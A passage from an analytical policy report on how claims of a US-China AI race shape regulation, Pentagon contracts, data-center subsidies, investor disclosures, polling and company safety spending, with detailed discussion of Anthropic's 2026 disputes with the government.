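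The government lifted the restriction on June 30. Its reasons for imposing it are hard to establish because it did not publish the letter. Fear of China may have contributed, but according to Anthropic, officials were worried about what the model could do regardless of who used it. The administration may instead have been punishing the company. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026) notes that the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March.

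Export control law gave officials a quick way to issue this order, though race rhetoric probably didn't cause it directly. Anthropic had supported wider use of that law against China, including the diffusion rule's controls on model weights. That rule was published and had a public comment period, whereas the June letter took effect at once and applied to one company. A government can use export controls in ways that supporters of those controls didn't intend, much as Mügge's theory of security aims inside regulation would predict.

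The dispute widened in July. The Internet Governance Project (2026) recounts critics' complaints that the review was voluntary in name only, because no large developer could risk refusing, and that it had no published standards or right of appeal. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI privately warned officials that Chinese developers were catching up through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Some in Washington talked about banning models with open weights, which anyone can download. Huang published a letter against restricting them, signed by more than 100 companies, including Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic. He argued that an open ecosystem was vital to American leadership, so the two sides were again asking for opposite policies in order to beat China.

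A request to pause research, for instance on codebreaking, would go further than a review of a finished model because it would affect which experiments a laboratory runs. Security officials could have good reason to request a pause even if no company had ever mentioned a race. The rivalry could also be an argument against a pause, because if other countries will find the same weaknesses, a pause mainly delays the people trying to repair them.

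### Does the China threat protect Anthropic?

Some critics see Anthropic's support for controls as a commercial strategy. In The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World’s Global Superpowers*, Nathan Leamer accuses the company of using export controls as "a rhetorical cudgel" to justify wider regulation that would entrench its position. Leamer runs Build American AI, an advocacy group tied to Leading the Future.

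Leamer points out that Anthropic sells intelligent closed models and says that the most intelligent models will decide the contest with China. He argues that Anthropic can afford the testing and reporting rules it asks for more easily than smaller companies can, and that its warnings about Chinese open models would lead to limits on open models in general, which would hurt American start-ups and universities. He thinks the greater danger is that China will sell the world cheap models that are good enough for most businesses.

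The criticism is weakest on chips, because export controls don't stop OpenAI, Google or an American start-up from buying processors and so can't protect Anthropic from its main competitors. The controls may well help Anthropic against Chinese developers, and they could leave more chips for American buyers, including Anthropic. Leamer accepts stronger enforcement against smuggling and the use of foreign data centers, so on chips he disagrees with Anthropic mostly about how much controls can achieve.

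He has a stronger case on open models. Anthropic doesn't release the weights of its leading models, so a ban on open models would remove cheaper competitors without restricting its own products. The safety argument also has some merit, because users can strip the safeguards from an open model and nobody can recall it. Officials can test that argument without deciding whether Anthropic is sincere, for example by asking whether a narrower rule on models with dangerous abilities would reduce the risk as much as a ban.

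The events of June also count against the idea that Anthropic wanted regulation only to protect itself. It lost its two best models for up to 18 days and, on the first of those days, repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. A company that wanted only protection would have had good reason to drop that position. However, the slow legal process Anthropic asked for would suit a large company with many lawyers better than sudden letters from the Commerce Department.

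### When the argument tightens rules

Race rhetoric raises the government's interest in the AI industry, which can lead to stricter controls as well as leniency. The cases suggest a rough way to predict which is more likely. The race argument favors loosening rules on how Americans build AI, such as state safety laws, because these rules seem to slow only the United States. It favors stricter controls on things a rival could obtain, such as chips or a model's weights.

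The H200 sales are the clearest exception, and they required a president who wanted good relations with Beijing. Frontier models don't fit the pattern neatly either, because Americans are hurrying to build them and a rival could use them. A developer that tells officials its models will decide which country leads the world gives them a reason to remove obstacles to its work, but also to inspect the models and choose who may use them.

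## Government contracts, subsidies and private capital

Besides relaxing rules, a government can help AI companies by buying their products and making data centers cheaper to build. Companies have used the race argument to ask for both, and some have also used it with investors, who supply much larger sums. Spending is better documented than persuasion, but the figures in the news often overstate what the government has paid.

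### Ceilings and commitments

The value of a federal contract can be measured in three ways, and the figures can differ widely. The ceiling is the most that agencies may order under the contract, obligations are the money they have legally committed, and outlays are the money they have paid. Reporters usually quote the ceiling, which is the largest figure and the first available. The public federal database USAspending lists obligations and outlays for each award, but defense awards appear about three months late and classified ones may never appear.

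Transformer credits Palantir with winning "up to $10b" in contracts while the company was warning about China. The figure apparently refers to an agreement the Army announced on July 31, 2025. The U.S. Army (2025) described $10 billion as the maximum potential value over up to ten years, "not any specific obligations or commitments." The Army guaranteed Palantir an undisclosed minimum payment. Defense-Aerospace's *U.S. Army Consolidates Software Buying Under $10B Deal With Palantir* explains that later orders depend on individual programs showing a need and finding the money, and that those programs can still buy from other companies. An Army official told Breaking Defense (2025) that the service didn't necessarily plan to spend the full amount.

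Much of this business already existed, because the agreement replaced 15 contracts with Palantir and 60 related ones. Even if the military spent the full $10 billion evenly over ten years, Palantir would receive $1 billion a year, less than the roughly $1.2 billion it earned from all U.S. government customers in 2024.

The same problem affects other contracts. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Extends Army Vantage Deal With $618.9 Million Contract* (2024) put the ceiling in its headline, but the contract's stated value was $400.7 million. The gap was much wider for OpenAI's June 2025 Pentagon award, which had a $200 million ceiling but an initial commitment of just under $2 million, or about 1%. Anthropic, Google and xAI received awards with the same ceiling in July.

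### Who won military work

Palantir and Scale AI argued most openly for a military AI race. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said that either America would own AI or China and Russia would. Axios' *Palantir's $10 billion Army contract continues its D.C. win streak* (2025) treated the contract as evidence of the company's rise in Washington and quoted Trump saying at an AI summit, "We buy a lot of things from Palantir."

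The Army also had ordinary reasons to sign, since a single agreement cut out resellers' fees and brought bulk discounts. According to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025), the Army had canceled plans for another $10 billion software purchase four months earlier. Palantir's relationship with the Army also long predates the current talk of an AI race. In 2016, the company won a lawsuit against the Army for failing to consider commercial software like its own.

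Political connections are another possible explanation. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, once employed Vice President Vance and gave $15 million to support his Senate campaign. Karp gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, has advised Karp.

Scale's $249 million deal in 2022 was a blanket purchase agreement, which sets terms for later orders, so the $249 million was also a ceiling. In March 2025, about six weeks after Wang's newspaper advertisement, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose Scale to lead Thunderforge, a project to use AI in military planning. Choosing a supplier usually takes months, so the process had probably begun before the advertisement ran.

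The four developers with $200 million ceilings are a better comparison because they received nearly identical awards. All four had a leading model, but they had talked about China to very different degrees. OpenAI had cited China in support of nearly every request it made to the White House, while Google had relied on that argument much less.

Political loyalty doesn't explain the four awards well either. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, fell out with Trump in June 2025, but the company still received its award in July. The award came days after xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler, so a safety failure didn't prevent it. However, a former Pentagon official told NBC News that xAI had not been under consideration when he left in March. Musk was working in the White House at the time, and his position may have helped get xAI considered.

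### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, but lost that position in a dispute over contract terms. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a strategy memo that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what its makers intend. He wanted AI contracts to permit any lawful use. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. Metz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security.

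On February 27, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) describes an argument by Anthropic's lawyer that the government typically reserves this label for companies from adversary countries. The Pentagon then canceled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. (The administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.)

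Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The courts disagreed:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains that her order blocks the wider campaign against the company but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.
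- In Washington, an appeals court upheld the separate designation on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law was meant for suppliers that might sabotage a product or steal data, not for a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, and the request was still pending in mid-November. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers and expected to move the rest by the end of that month.

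The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's terms had some basis. A military wants to know that its tools will work when it needs them, and Lawfare reports that the government claimed to fear undisclosed limits inside Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", as quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. But the Pentagon could have bought from another company. Instead, it required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while telling contractors that the company was too risky to use. Security concerns alone don't easily explain doing both, and a wish to punish Anthropic is a better fit.

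Anthropic's warnings about China did not protect it from the ban. Less than three months earlier, Chhabra had told senators that Chinese developers were copying American models to make up for a shortage of chips. During the dispute, Emil Michael, then the Pentagon's technology chief, also cited China in arguing against the company. He told CBS News that the military had to prepare for what China was doing and could not accept written limits on defending itself.

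OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of Trump's order. It accepted use for any lawful purpose, but said the agreement respected limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons much like Anthropic's. If so, the administration may have treated the two companies differently less because of the limits than because of who would enforce them or which company it trusted. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a pro-Trump super PAC, while Anthropic was funding a group that supports AI regulation.

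### Rhetoric, product or loyalty?

| Company | Race rhetoric | Relations with the administration | Military work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | Strong, mostly about military AI | Close | Army agreement with a $10 billion ceiling |
| Scale AI | Strong, mostly about military AI | Close, through a former executive in the White House | Thunderforge |
| OpenAI | Strong, in support of many requests | Good | $200 million ceiling, then a classified agreement |
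| Google | Moderate | Fair | $200 million ceiling |
| xAI | Less prominent | Close, then hostile, then better | $200 million ceiling, then a classified agreement |
| Anthropic | Strong, mostly about chips | Poor | $200 million ceiling, then exclusion |

Having a leading product best predicts which companies the Pentagon considered in 2025. Political relations and willingness to accept the Pentagon's terms better explain which of them it kept in 2026. These two factors are hard to separate, because the administration turned against Anthropic most openly over its refusal of the terms. Race rhetoric predicts little in this group, since Anthropic used it about as strongly as the companies that kept their work.

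The six companies are a biased sample, however, because each won something. To see whether rhetoric raises a company's chances, a researcher would also need to study companies that made the same argument and won nothing. The race argument could also have increased the Pentagon's total AI budget without affecting how officials divided it. Every supplier would then benefit, including those that didn't make the argument, and comparing companies would not reveal the effect.

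### Help with data centers

Developers have asked for several kinds of public help with the buildings and electricity that AI needs. The race argument worked better for some requests than for others.

| Help | Grounds companies gave | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Support for Stargate, January 2025 | American leadership, jobs and national security | Trump hosted the announcement and offered emergency measures to speed up power projects, but no federal money |
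| Faster permits and federal land | China can build power plants and data centers faster | Biden offered federal sites in January 2025, and Trump shortened reviews and offered sites that July |
| Wider tax credits, October 2025 | American manufacturers need help to compete with China | Congress had not granted them by the end of 2025 |
| A federal loan guarantee, November 2025 | It would make borrowing for AI chips cheaper | The White House ruled out a bailout |

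Stargate is a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX to spend $500 billion on American data centers over four years. They announced it at the White House on the day Wang's advertisement appeared. The money was to be private, and construction at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had started in 2024, but many people took Stargate for a government program because Trump presented it. The announcement brought the companies publicity and Trump's public commitment to their success.

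Permits and land are the clearest gains. Biden and Trump disagreed about most AI policy, yet both let developers build on federal land. Biden attached conditions, including that developers add enough clean power to match what their data centers used. Trump revoked Biden's order but still offered federal land, and his Energy Department chose sites in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee. Builders and energy companies had complained about slow permits for decades before anyone mentioned an AI race, so AI companies were adding another argument for a change that others already wanted.

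OpenAI's tax request was much more expensive. In a letter to the White House science office, Chris Lehane asked for a 35% tax credit for chip factories to be extended to AI data centers, servers and electrical equipment such as transformers. If all of Stargate's planned spending had qualified, the credit would have been worth up to $175 billion. Lehane wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. He also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers.

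On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a conference that the government might "backstop" the financing of AI chips. Such a guarantee lowers interest rates because taxpayers repay the lenders if the borrower can't. Friar withdrew the remark within hours. The next day, David Sacks wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because America had at least five major frontier developers and others would take the place of any that failed. Sam Altman then said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centers. He distinguished these from guarantees for American chip factories, which the company had discussed with officials.

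Sacks believed in the race as firmly as any company did, but his reply shows why that belief doesn't necessarily help a particular firm. If the aim is for America to win, the government needs strong American developers, but OpenAI doesn't have to be one of them.

Some public money reached AI infrastructure less directly. Later that November, the Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft had agreed to buy. The tax law Trump signed in July 2025 also let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately. That was worth billions to companies buying chips for data centers, but it applied to every industry, and business groups had wanted it for years. An AI company can therefore receive a large subsidy that its China rhetoric did very little to secure.

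### What investors hear about China

Before a company sells shares to the public, it must publish a filing that describes its business and its risks. Palantir listed among the risks in its 2020 filing that it would not work with the Chinese Communist Party, and acknowledged that this could limit its growth. The disclosure was also partly a statement of loyalty.

Anthropic's October 2026 filing warned that stricter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). The company has seldom pressed this version of the race argument in Washington. Most of what it told investors about China, though, concerned financial risks to the company. It could lose customers because of the rivalry, a conflict over Taiwan could disrupt its chip supply for years, and Chinese groups could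 steal its models or imitate them cheaply. It also warned that export restrictions like those that took two of its models offline in June could return.

This is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe. Companies list even unlikely risks because investors may sue over an undisclosed one, and a company would not use the risk section to describe the benefits of beating China. In the opening pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which are more of a sales pitch, Anthropic described its purpose as developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity" and did not mention China.

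Anthropic also treated its political position as a risk. It expressed concern about "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It also warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could damage its reputation however the courts ruled, and could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

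Leopold Aschenbrenner came closer to turning the race argument into an investment. Shortly after publishing his essay *Situational Awareness*, he launched a fund with the same name. Transformer reports that the fund manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy companies, chips and data centers, and calls the race narrative his "lucrative investment thesis". But the essay also predicted that AI would improve very quickly and need enormous amounts of electricity. An investor who believed only that part would buy the same shares, because American companies competing with each other need chips and electricity whether or not China is racing.

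Venture capital firms that invest in defense use the argument more directly. When Andreessen Horowitz announced about $15 billion in new funds in January 2026, Ben Horowitz wrote that the firm's mission was to help America win the next hundred years of technology. About $1.2 billion was for a fund that invests in areas such as defense and manufacturing. The firm had already raised the money by then, so the post can't have attracted it, although he may have told investors similar things in private.

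Wars and military orders explain much of investors' interest in defense companies. Anduril, an American maker of military drones and software, raised $2.5 billion in June 2025 after its revenue roughly doubled in a year to about $1 billion. In the same month, the German defense AI company Helsing raised €600 million. Helsing mainly appealed to Europe's need to defend itself against Russia, so investors were willing to fund military AI for reasons other than an American race against China.

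### What happened to share prices after DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, erasing nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors apparently worried that developers would need fewer of Nvidia's chips if good models could be this cheap. The fall suggests that fear of China does not automatically make investors favor American AI companies.

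Economists can examine such a day with an event study, estimating how much a share would normally have moved given the rest of the market and treating the remainder as the effect of the news. The Nasdaq index fell about 3% that day. If Nvidia usually moved twice as much as the index, a 6% fall would have been normal and the other 11 points would be the effect of the news.

This method could estimate the effect of DeepSeek's model, but not the effect of what people said about it, because the talk and the technical news reached investors together. Sacks argued on the same day that DeepSeek proved Trump right to repeal Biden's order, and Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. To isolate the effect of rhetoric, a study would need speeches about China that contained no new facts and came on days with little other news. No well-known study has done this. OpenAI and Scale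 also had no public share price, so a researcher could study only their occasional funding rounds. OpenAI announced a $40 billion round two months after the fall. This shows that the shock didn't drive its investors away, but not whether they invested to beat China or to own part of a fast-growing company.

### Growth as the simpler explanation

Anthropic raised a record sum in its share offering while it was fighting the government. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the company had sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion. The price rose 17% on the first day, which valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion. Two weeks before the February ban, private investors had valued it at $380 billion. Its value more than quadrupled while it lost its Pentagon work and the Commerce Department forced it to suspend two models.

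Revenue explains this far better than politics does. Channelchek's *Anthropic Files for IPO as Revenue Surges to $16.3 Billion* gives that figure for the first half of 2026, up from about $1.2 billion a year earlier. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes the company's lead over OpenAI and xAI largely to its early focus on business customers. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic took in revenue equal to the Pentagon award's full $200 million ceiling about every 26 hours.

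The ban threatened much larger sums, because other military contractors might also have dropped Claude. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Investors evidently decided that it could survive this. The court rulings came in the same months as the rise in revenue, so the offering can't show how much more Anthropic might have been worth without the dispute.

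At $1.75 trillion, investors were paying about 26 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, so they were mostly buying expectations. Race rhetoric could raise those expectations by making the prize seem enormous and the winner's position permanent. But the race that matters most to shareholders is between companies. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as Anthropic's argument that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. That argument would attract capital and put pressure on the company to hurry even if investors knew nothing about Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek.

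## Polls and survey experiments on the race argument

AI companies and their backers also make the race argument to the public. Andreessen Horowitz's website against SB 1047 addressed ordinary Californians, and the American Edge Project bought television advertisements. The argument's success may depend partly on whether voters accept it, even though they don't award contracts or sign executive orders.

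A poll can measure how many people agree with the race argument, but not whether hearing it changed their minds. If 60% of voters favor stricter AI rules, support might have been 70% without years of talk about China, or it might still have been 60%. Researchers can test the argument's effect with a survey experiment, in which they show it to a randomly chosen group of respondents and compare their answers with those of the other respondents. These experiments usually measure the effect of reading one message once, whereas voters may hear the race argument for years.

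### What Americans believe about the race

Many Americans accept part of the race argument. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults in which 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, and another 34% said it was somewhat important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% against 34%), and people over 64 were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a race for dominance.

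In Pew's survey, 36% of Americans said China was more advanced in AI than the United States, 12% said the United States was more advanced, and a third weren't sure. Yet even Graylin, who considers the gap small, puts American models two or three months ahead. A company's warning that China might soon catch up is therefore milder than what many voters already believe. The belief that China is ahead also complicates polls about risking America's lead, because people who hold it see no lead to lose by choosing safety.

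None of these questions mentioned any downside to American leadership. A voter can want America to lead and also want strict rules, as Gallup found when it asked about both.

### Polls that force a choice

Respondents in four polls had to weigh caution against speed or America's position. Fox News (2025) surveyed 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, and *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) summarizes the results. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that the polling company Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Politico polled more than 2,000 adults in September, and *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the main findings. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Inquire, a firm run by a Republican pollster,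 surveyed 501 likely voters in Iowa and 504 in Ohio in October.

| Poll | Choice | Result | By party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% for care | Majorities in all groups for care |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if America potentially cedes its lead to China | Majority for stricter rules | More Republicans for than against, with stronger support among Democrats and independents |
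| Politico, September 2026 | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk | Split | Trump voters especially likely to prioritize the lead |
| Inquire, October 2026 | Reasonable safety measures even if America is "not always first", or innovation first with fewer rules | 67% for safety in both states | Republicans for safety by 50% to 39% in Iowa and 56% to 38% in Ohio |

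The Politico result stands out, possibly because Fox News mentioned no downside to being careful and Inquire mentioned only a mild one. Few people oppose "reasonable" measures, and a country that is not always first could still be first most of the time. But Change Research described the downside bluntly and still found a majority for safety. People may be more willing to risk the lead for rules than for a general slowdown, because they can imagine rules that hardly slow anyone.

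In Politico's poll, Trump and Harris voters disagreed more about pausing AI development than about its danger. According to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Harris voters favored a pause by 58% to 28%, but Trump voters by only 44% to 40%. The race argument could explain this difference if it gave Trump voters a reason to continue despite the danger, but they may instead have trusted Trump, who had rejected a slowdown that month, or seen greater benefits in AI.

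The Iowa figure for Republicans could reflect sampling error. The poll had a margin of error of 4.4 points in each state, but the margin is wider for a single party. If about half of the Iowa sample were Republicans, the margin on the 11-point gap between their two answers would be nearly 12 points. Ohio's 18-point gap is more reliable. Stanciuc notes that Inquire didn't say who paid for the poll.

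Inquire also tested support for ten measures. The most popular was keeping the most dangerous AI out of enemy hands (94% in Iowa and 93% in Ohio), but most voters also wanted the government to test models before release (85% in Iowa and 87% in Ohio). Change Research found a similar combination in March 2025, when most voters wanted both to slow China's AI development and to have stricter American rules, even if those rules made American companies less competitive.

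### Two questions, 22 points apart

Two polls from September 2026 show how much answers can vary with the question. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reproduces the wording of both questions, neither of which mentioned China.

| | CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | Quinnipiac University, September 24–27 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2,051 adults | 1,202 adults |
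| What companies might stop or slow | AI development | Developing powerful AI systems "until their safety can be evaluated" |
| Stop | 12% | 30% |
| Slow down | 43% | 47% |
| Keep the current pace | 37% | 14% |
| Go faster | 7% | 5% |

Quinnipiac found 77% in favor of stopping or slowing down and CBS found 55%. The difference is far larger than sampling error would normally produce. Quinnipiac's wording gave people a reason to stop and implied that the stop would be temporary. It also referred to "powerful" systems, which sound more dangerous than AI in general. The pollsters surveyed different samples about a week apart, so wording may not explain the whole gap. To measure the effect of wording, a pollster would have to give each version to a random half of the same sample.

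A company or a safety group could commission a poll that favors its position by giving a reason for only one of the answers. If a few words about testing can raise support for slowing down by many points, mentioning China might lower it by as much.

Question wording can also change which side has a majority within a party. In the CBS poll, 41% of Republicans wanted companies to stop or slow down, compared with 68% of Democrats. A week later, 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, that AI was developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) adds that the parties gave similar priority to human control of AI but differed more over competition with other countries. Some Republicans may think AI is moving too fast and still not want American companies to slow down.

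### An early experiment on arms race messages

The best-known American experiment on this subject predates ChatGPT. In June 2018, two researchers at Oxford surveyed 2,000 American adults and published the results as Zhang and Dafoe (2019), *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The others read a short news article with one of three messages:

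- **Stay ahead.** The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. The article quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- **Risk of war.** The arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely. The article quoted Elon Musk.
- **Common humanity.** This article gave the same warning about war but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. One supported more investment in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other supported cooperation with China, even if this meant "giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages."

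Most of the messages had little effect. The call to stay ahead of China, which is closest to what companies say, had no clear effect on agreement with either military investment or cooperation. Musk's warning about war reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. Its readers were also more likely to treat investment and cooperation as alternatives, whereas the other groups agreed about equally with both.

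Race rhetoric may work despite these results. Even the people who read no article had read about an arms race, so the experiment measured only the effect of adding a second message. The statements concerned military spending and cooperation, not rules for AI companies. The one clear effect also needs to be replicated. Three messages and two statements made six comparisons, and if no message had worked, the usual statistical standard would still produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time.

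### Rivalry and personal data in China

A later experiment in China did find that talk of rivalry could help companies. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) reminded randomly chosen internet users of either AI competition with the United States or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. They then asked how willing people were to share personal data with private companies, the central government and local government.

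The reminders made people more willing to share data with private companies and more likely to see data as a key factor in Chinese companies' success in AI. Men and people with a college education reacted more strongly, so Lee and colleagues think nationalism was probably the reason. This explanation is less certain than the effect, because the researchers could randomly assign the reminders but not nationalism. They registered the trial as *Tech Competition, Nationalism, and Data Privacy Perception* (2021) in May 2021, before it was due to begin.

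In this study, a reminder of foreign rivalry led people to say they would share valuable data with domestic companies, at some sacrifice to themselves. Americans might likewise accept weaker protection if they thought it would help their country's developers. But people may react more strongly to sanctions a foreign government has already imposed than to an executive's warning about the future. It is also easier for people to say they would share data than to share it.

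### Choosing between regulatory packages

Political scientists often study trade-offs with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features a computer has combined at random. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in three ways:

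| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who writes the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Level | National | International |

For example, someone might choose between a national safety rule written by a government and an international innovation rule written by companies. Any of the three features could explain that one choice. But across about 128,000 choices, safety and innovation proposals had the same mix of other features on average, so researchers can isolate the effect of purpose.

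People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. This understates the preference, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of the pairs. It implies that people chose safety about 60% of the time when the purposes differed. The 12-point gap was about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. The United States had one of the widest gaps between safety and innovation, while the gap in China was too small to be statistically clear.

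American respondents had no clear preference between national and international rules. In May, Fox News (2026) also found voters split, with 51% wanting to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanting to act independently. About six in ten Democrats favored coordination, and about six in ten Republicans opposed it. The split matters for proposals like Amodei's, whose last step requires working with China.

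The conjoint experiment didn't test the race argument itself, because no proposal would have made anyone's country lose its lead. The introduction to the warfare questions did mention battlefield advantage, and people still preferred safety. Researchers could add a fourth feature, such as whether a rule would leave America a year ahead of China, level with it or a year behind. They could then calculate how much of a lead people would give up for safety, and show half the respondents an executive's warning about China to see whether it changed the answer. No published experiment seems to have tested how such a warning affects Americans' support for AI safety rules.

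### Voters and officials

If most voters want rules but federal officials prefer speed, a company can get the policy it wants without persuading the public, as Blair did when he took Britain into the Iraq war. Lobbying and personal access to officials would then be more useful than advertisements about China.

Politicians can also ignore a majority that wants AI rules if those people vote on other issues. More than seven in ten voters in Iowa and Ohio told Inquire they would be more likely to support a Senate candidate who backed AI safety. But people readily agree with such statements, and AI seems to have decided few votes in the midterms. Voters who want rules may also not know which party to support, since 39% of adults told AP-NORC that neither party could be trusted to handle AI well.

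The polls help address Dür's warning that a lobby can look powerful when it merely wants what voters want. Public demand is a poor explanation for federal leniency in general, but a better one for Trump's refusal to slow AI down. His own voters were almost evenly divided over a pause, so he could have been listening to them rather than to any company.

Much less is known about what officials think. No published survey seems to have asked members of Congress or their staff to choose between safety rules and America's lead. The evidence that they accept the race argument comes from speeches, decisions and remarks like Samm Sacks's about the power of the word "China" in Washington, and a senator might repeat the argument in public without believing it. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety to innovation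 less strongly than others did. Many officials belong to this group, but so do many people who are never lobbied about AI, so the finding may not apply to officials.

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff tested messages about AI on American state legislators, an experiment they describe in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*. Some messages told a story, for example about growing competition between the United States and China or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others gave factual information or only a basic description of the organization involved. The researchers recorded whether legislators clicked on the material or signed up for a webinar.

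Stories increased this engagement by 30% compared with the basic description, which would mean 13 legislators in a hundred instead of 10. Factual information worked just as well. A story about China can evidently get a legislator's attention, but so can a story about a wrongful arrest, which supports stricter rules. Researchers would have to ask legislators about a particular rule afterwards, or check their votes on it, to find out whether the race argument changes what they support.

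## Safety spending and safety commitments at AI companies

The last step in the suspected effect of race rhetoric is that developers spend less on safety. This step has the poorest data because safety budgets, unlike laws, contracts and share prices, mostly leave no public record.

### Why the totals don't exist

American accounting rules require public companies to disclose what they spend on research and development, but they don't define safety research as a separate category. The research group Epoch AI divided the 2025 spending of three AI companies into computing for research and development, other computing, staff, and everything else. Safety work could fall under any of these categories. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in total, including $4.1 billion for training models.

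A standard for what counts as safety spending would be hard to write, because much safety work also serves a commercial purpose. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell. Guarding a model's weights against theft keeps them from terrorists and also protects trade secrets. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (Askayo, 2026) describes filters that cut the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4% but use a meaningful amount of additional computing. Those filters run while Claude answers customers, so an accountant could reasonably classify them as either a safety expense or a cost of serving customers.

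Competition also gives companies a reason to keep the details secret. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the outside evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." A company worried about this is unlikely to publish a detailed account of how it divides its chips.

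### Five substitutes and their biases

Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures, each of which can mislead in its own way.

| Measure | What it captures | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing | Chips running safety research | Understates work that needs people more than chips |
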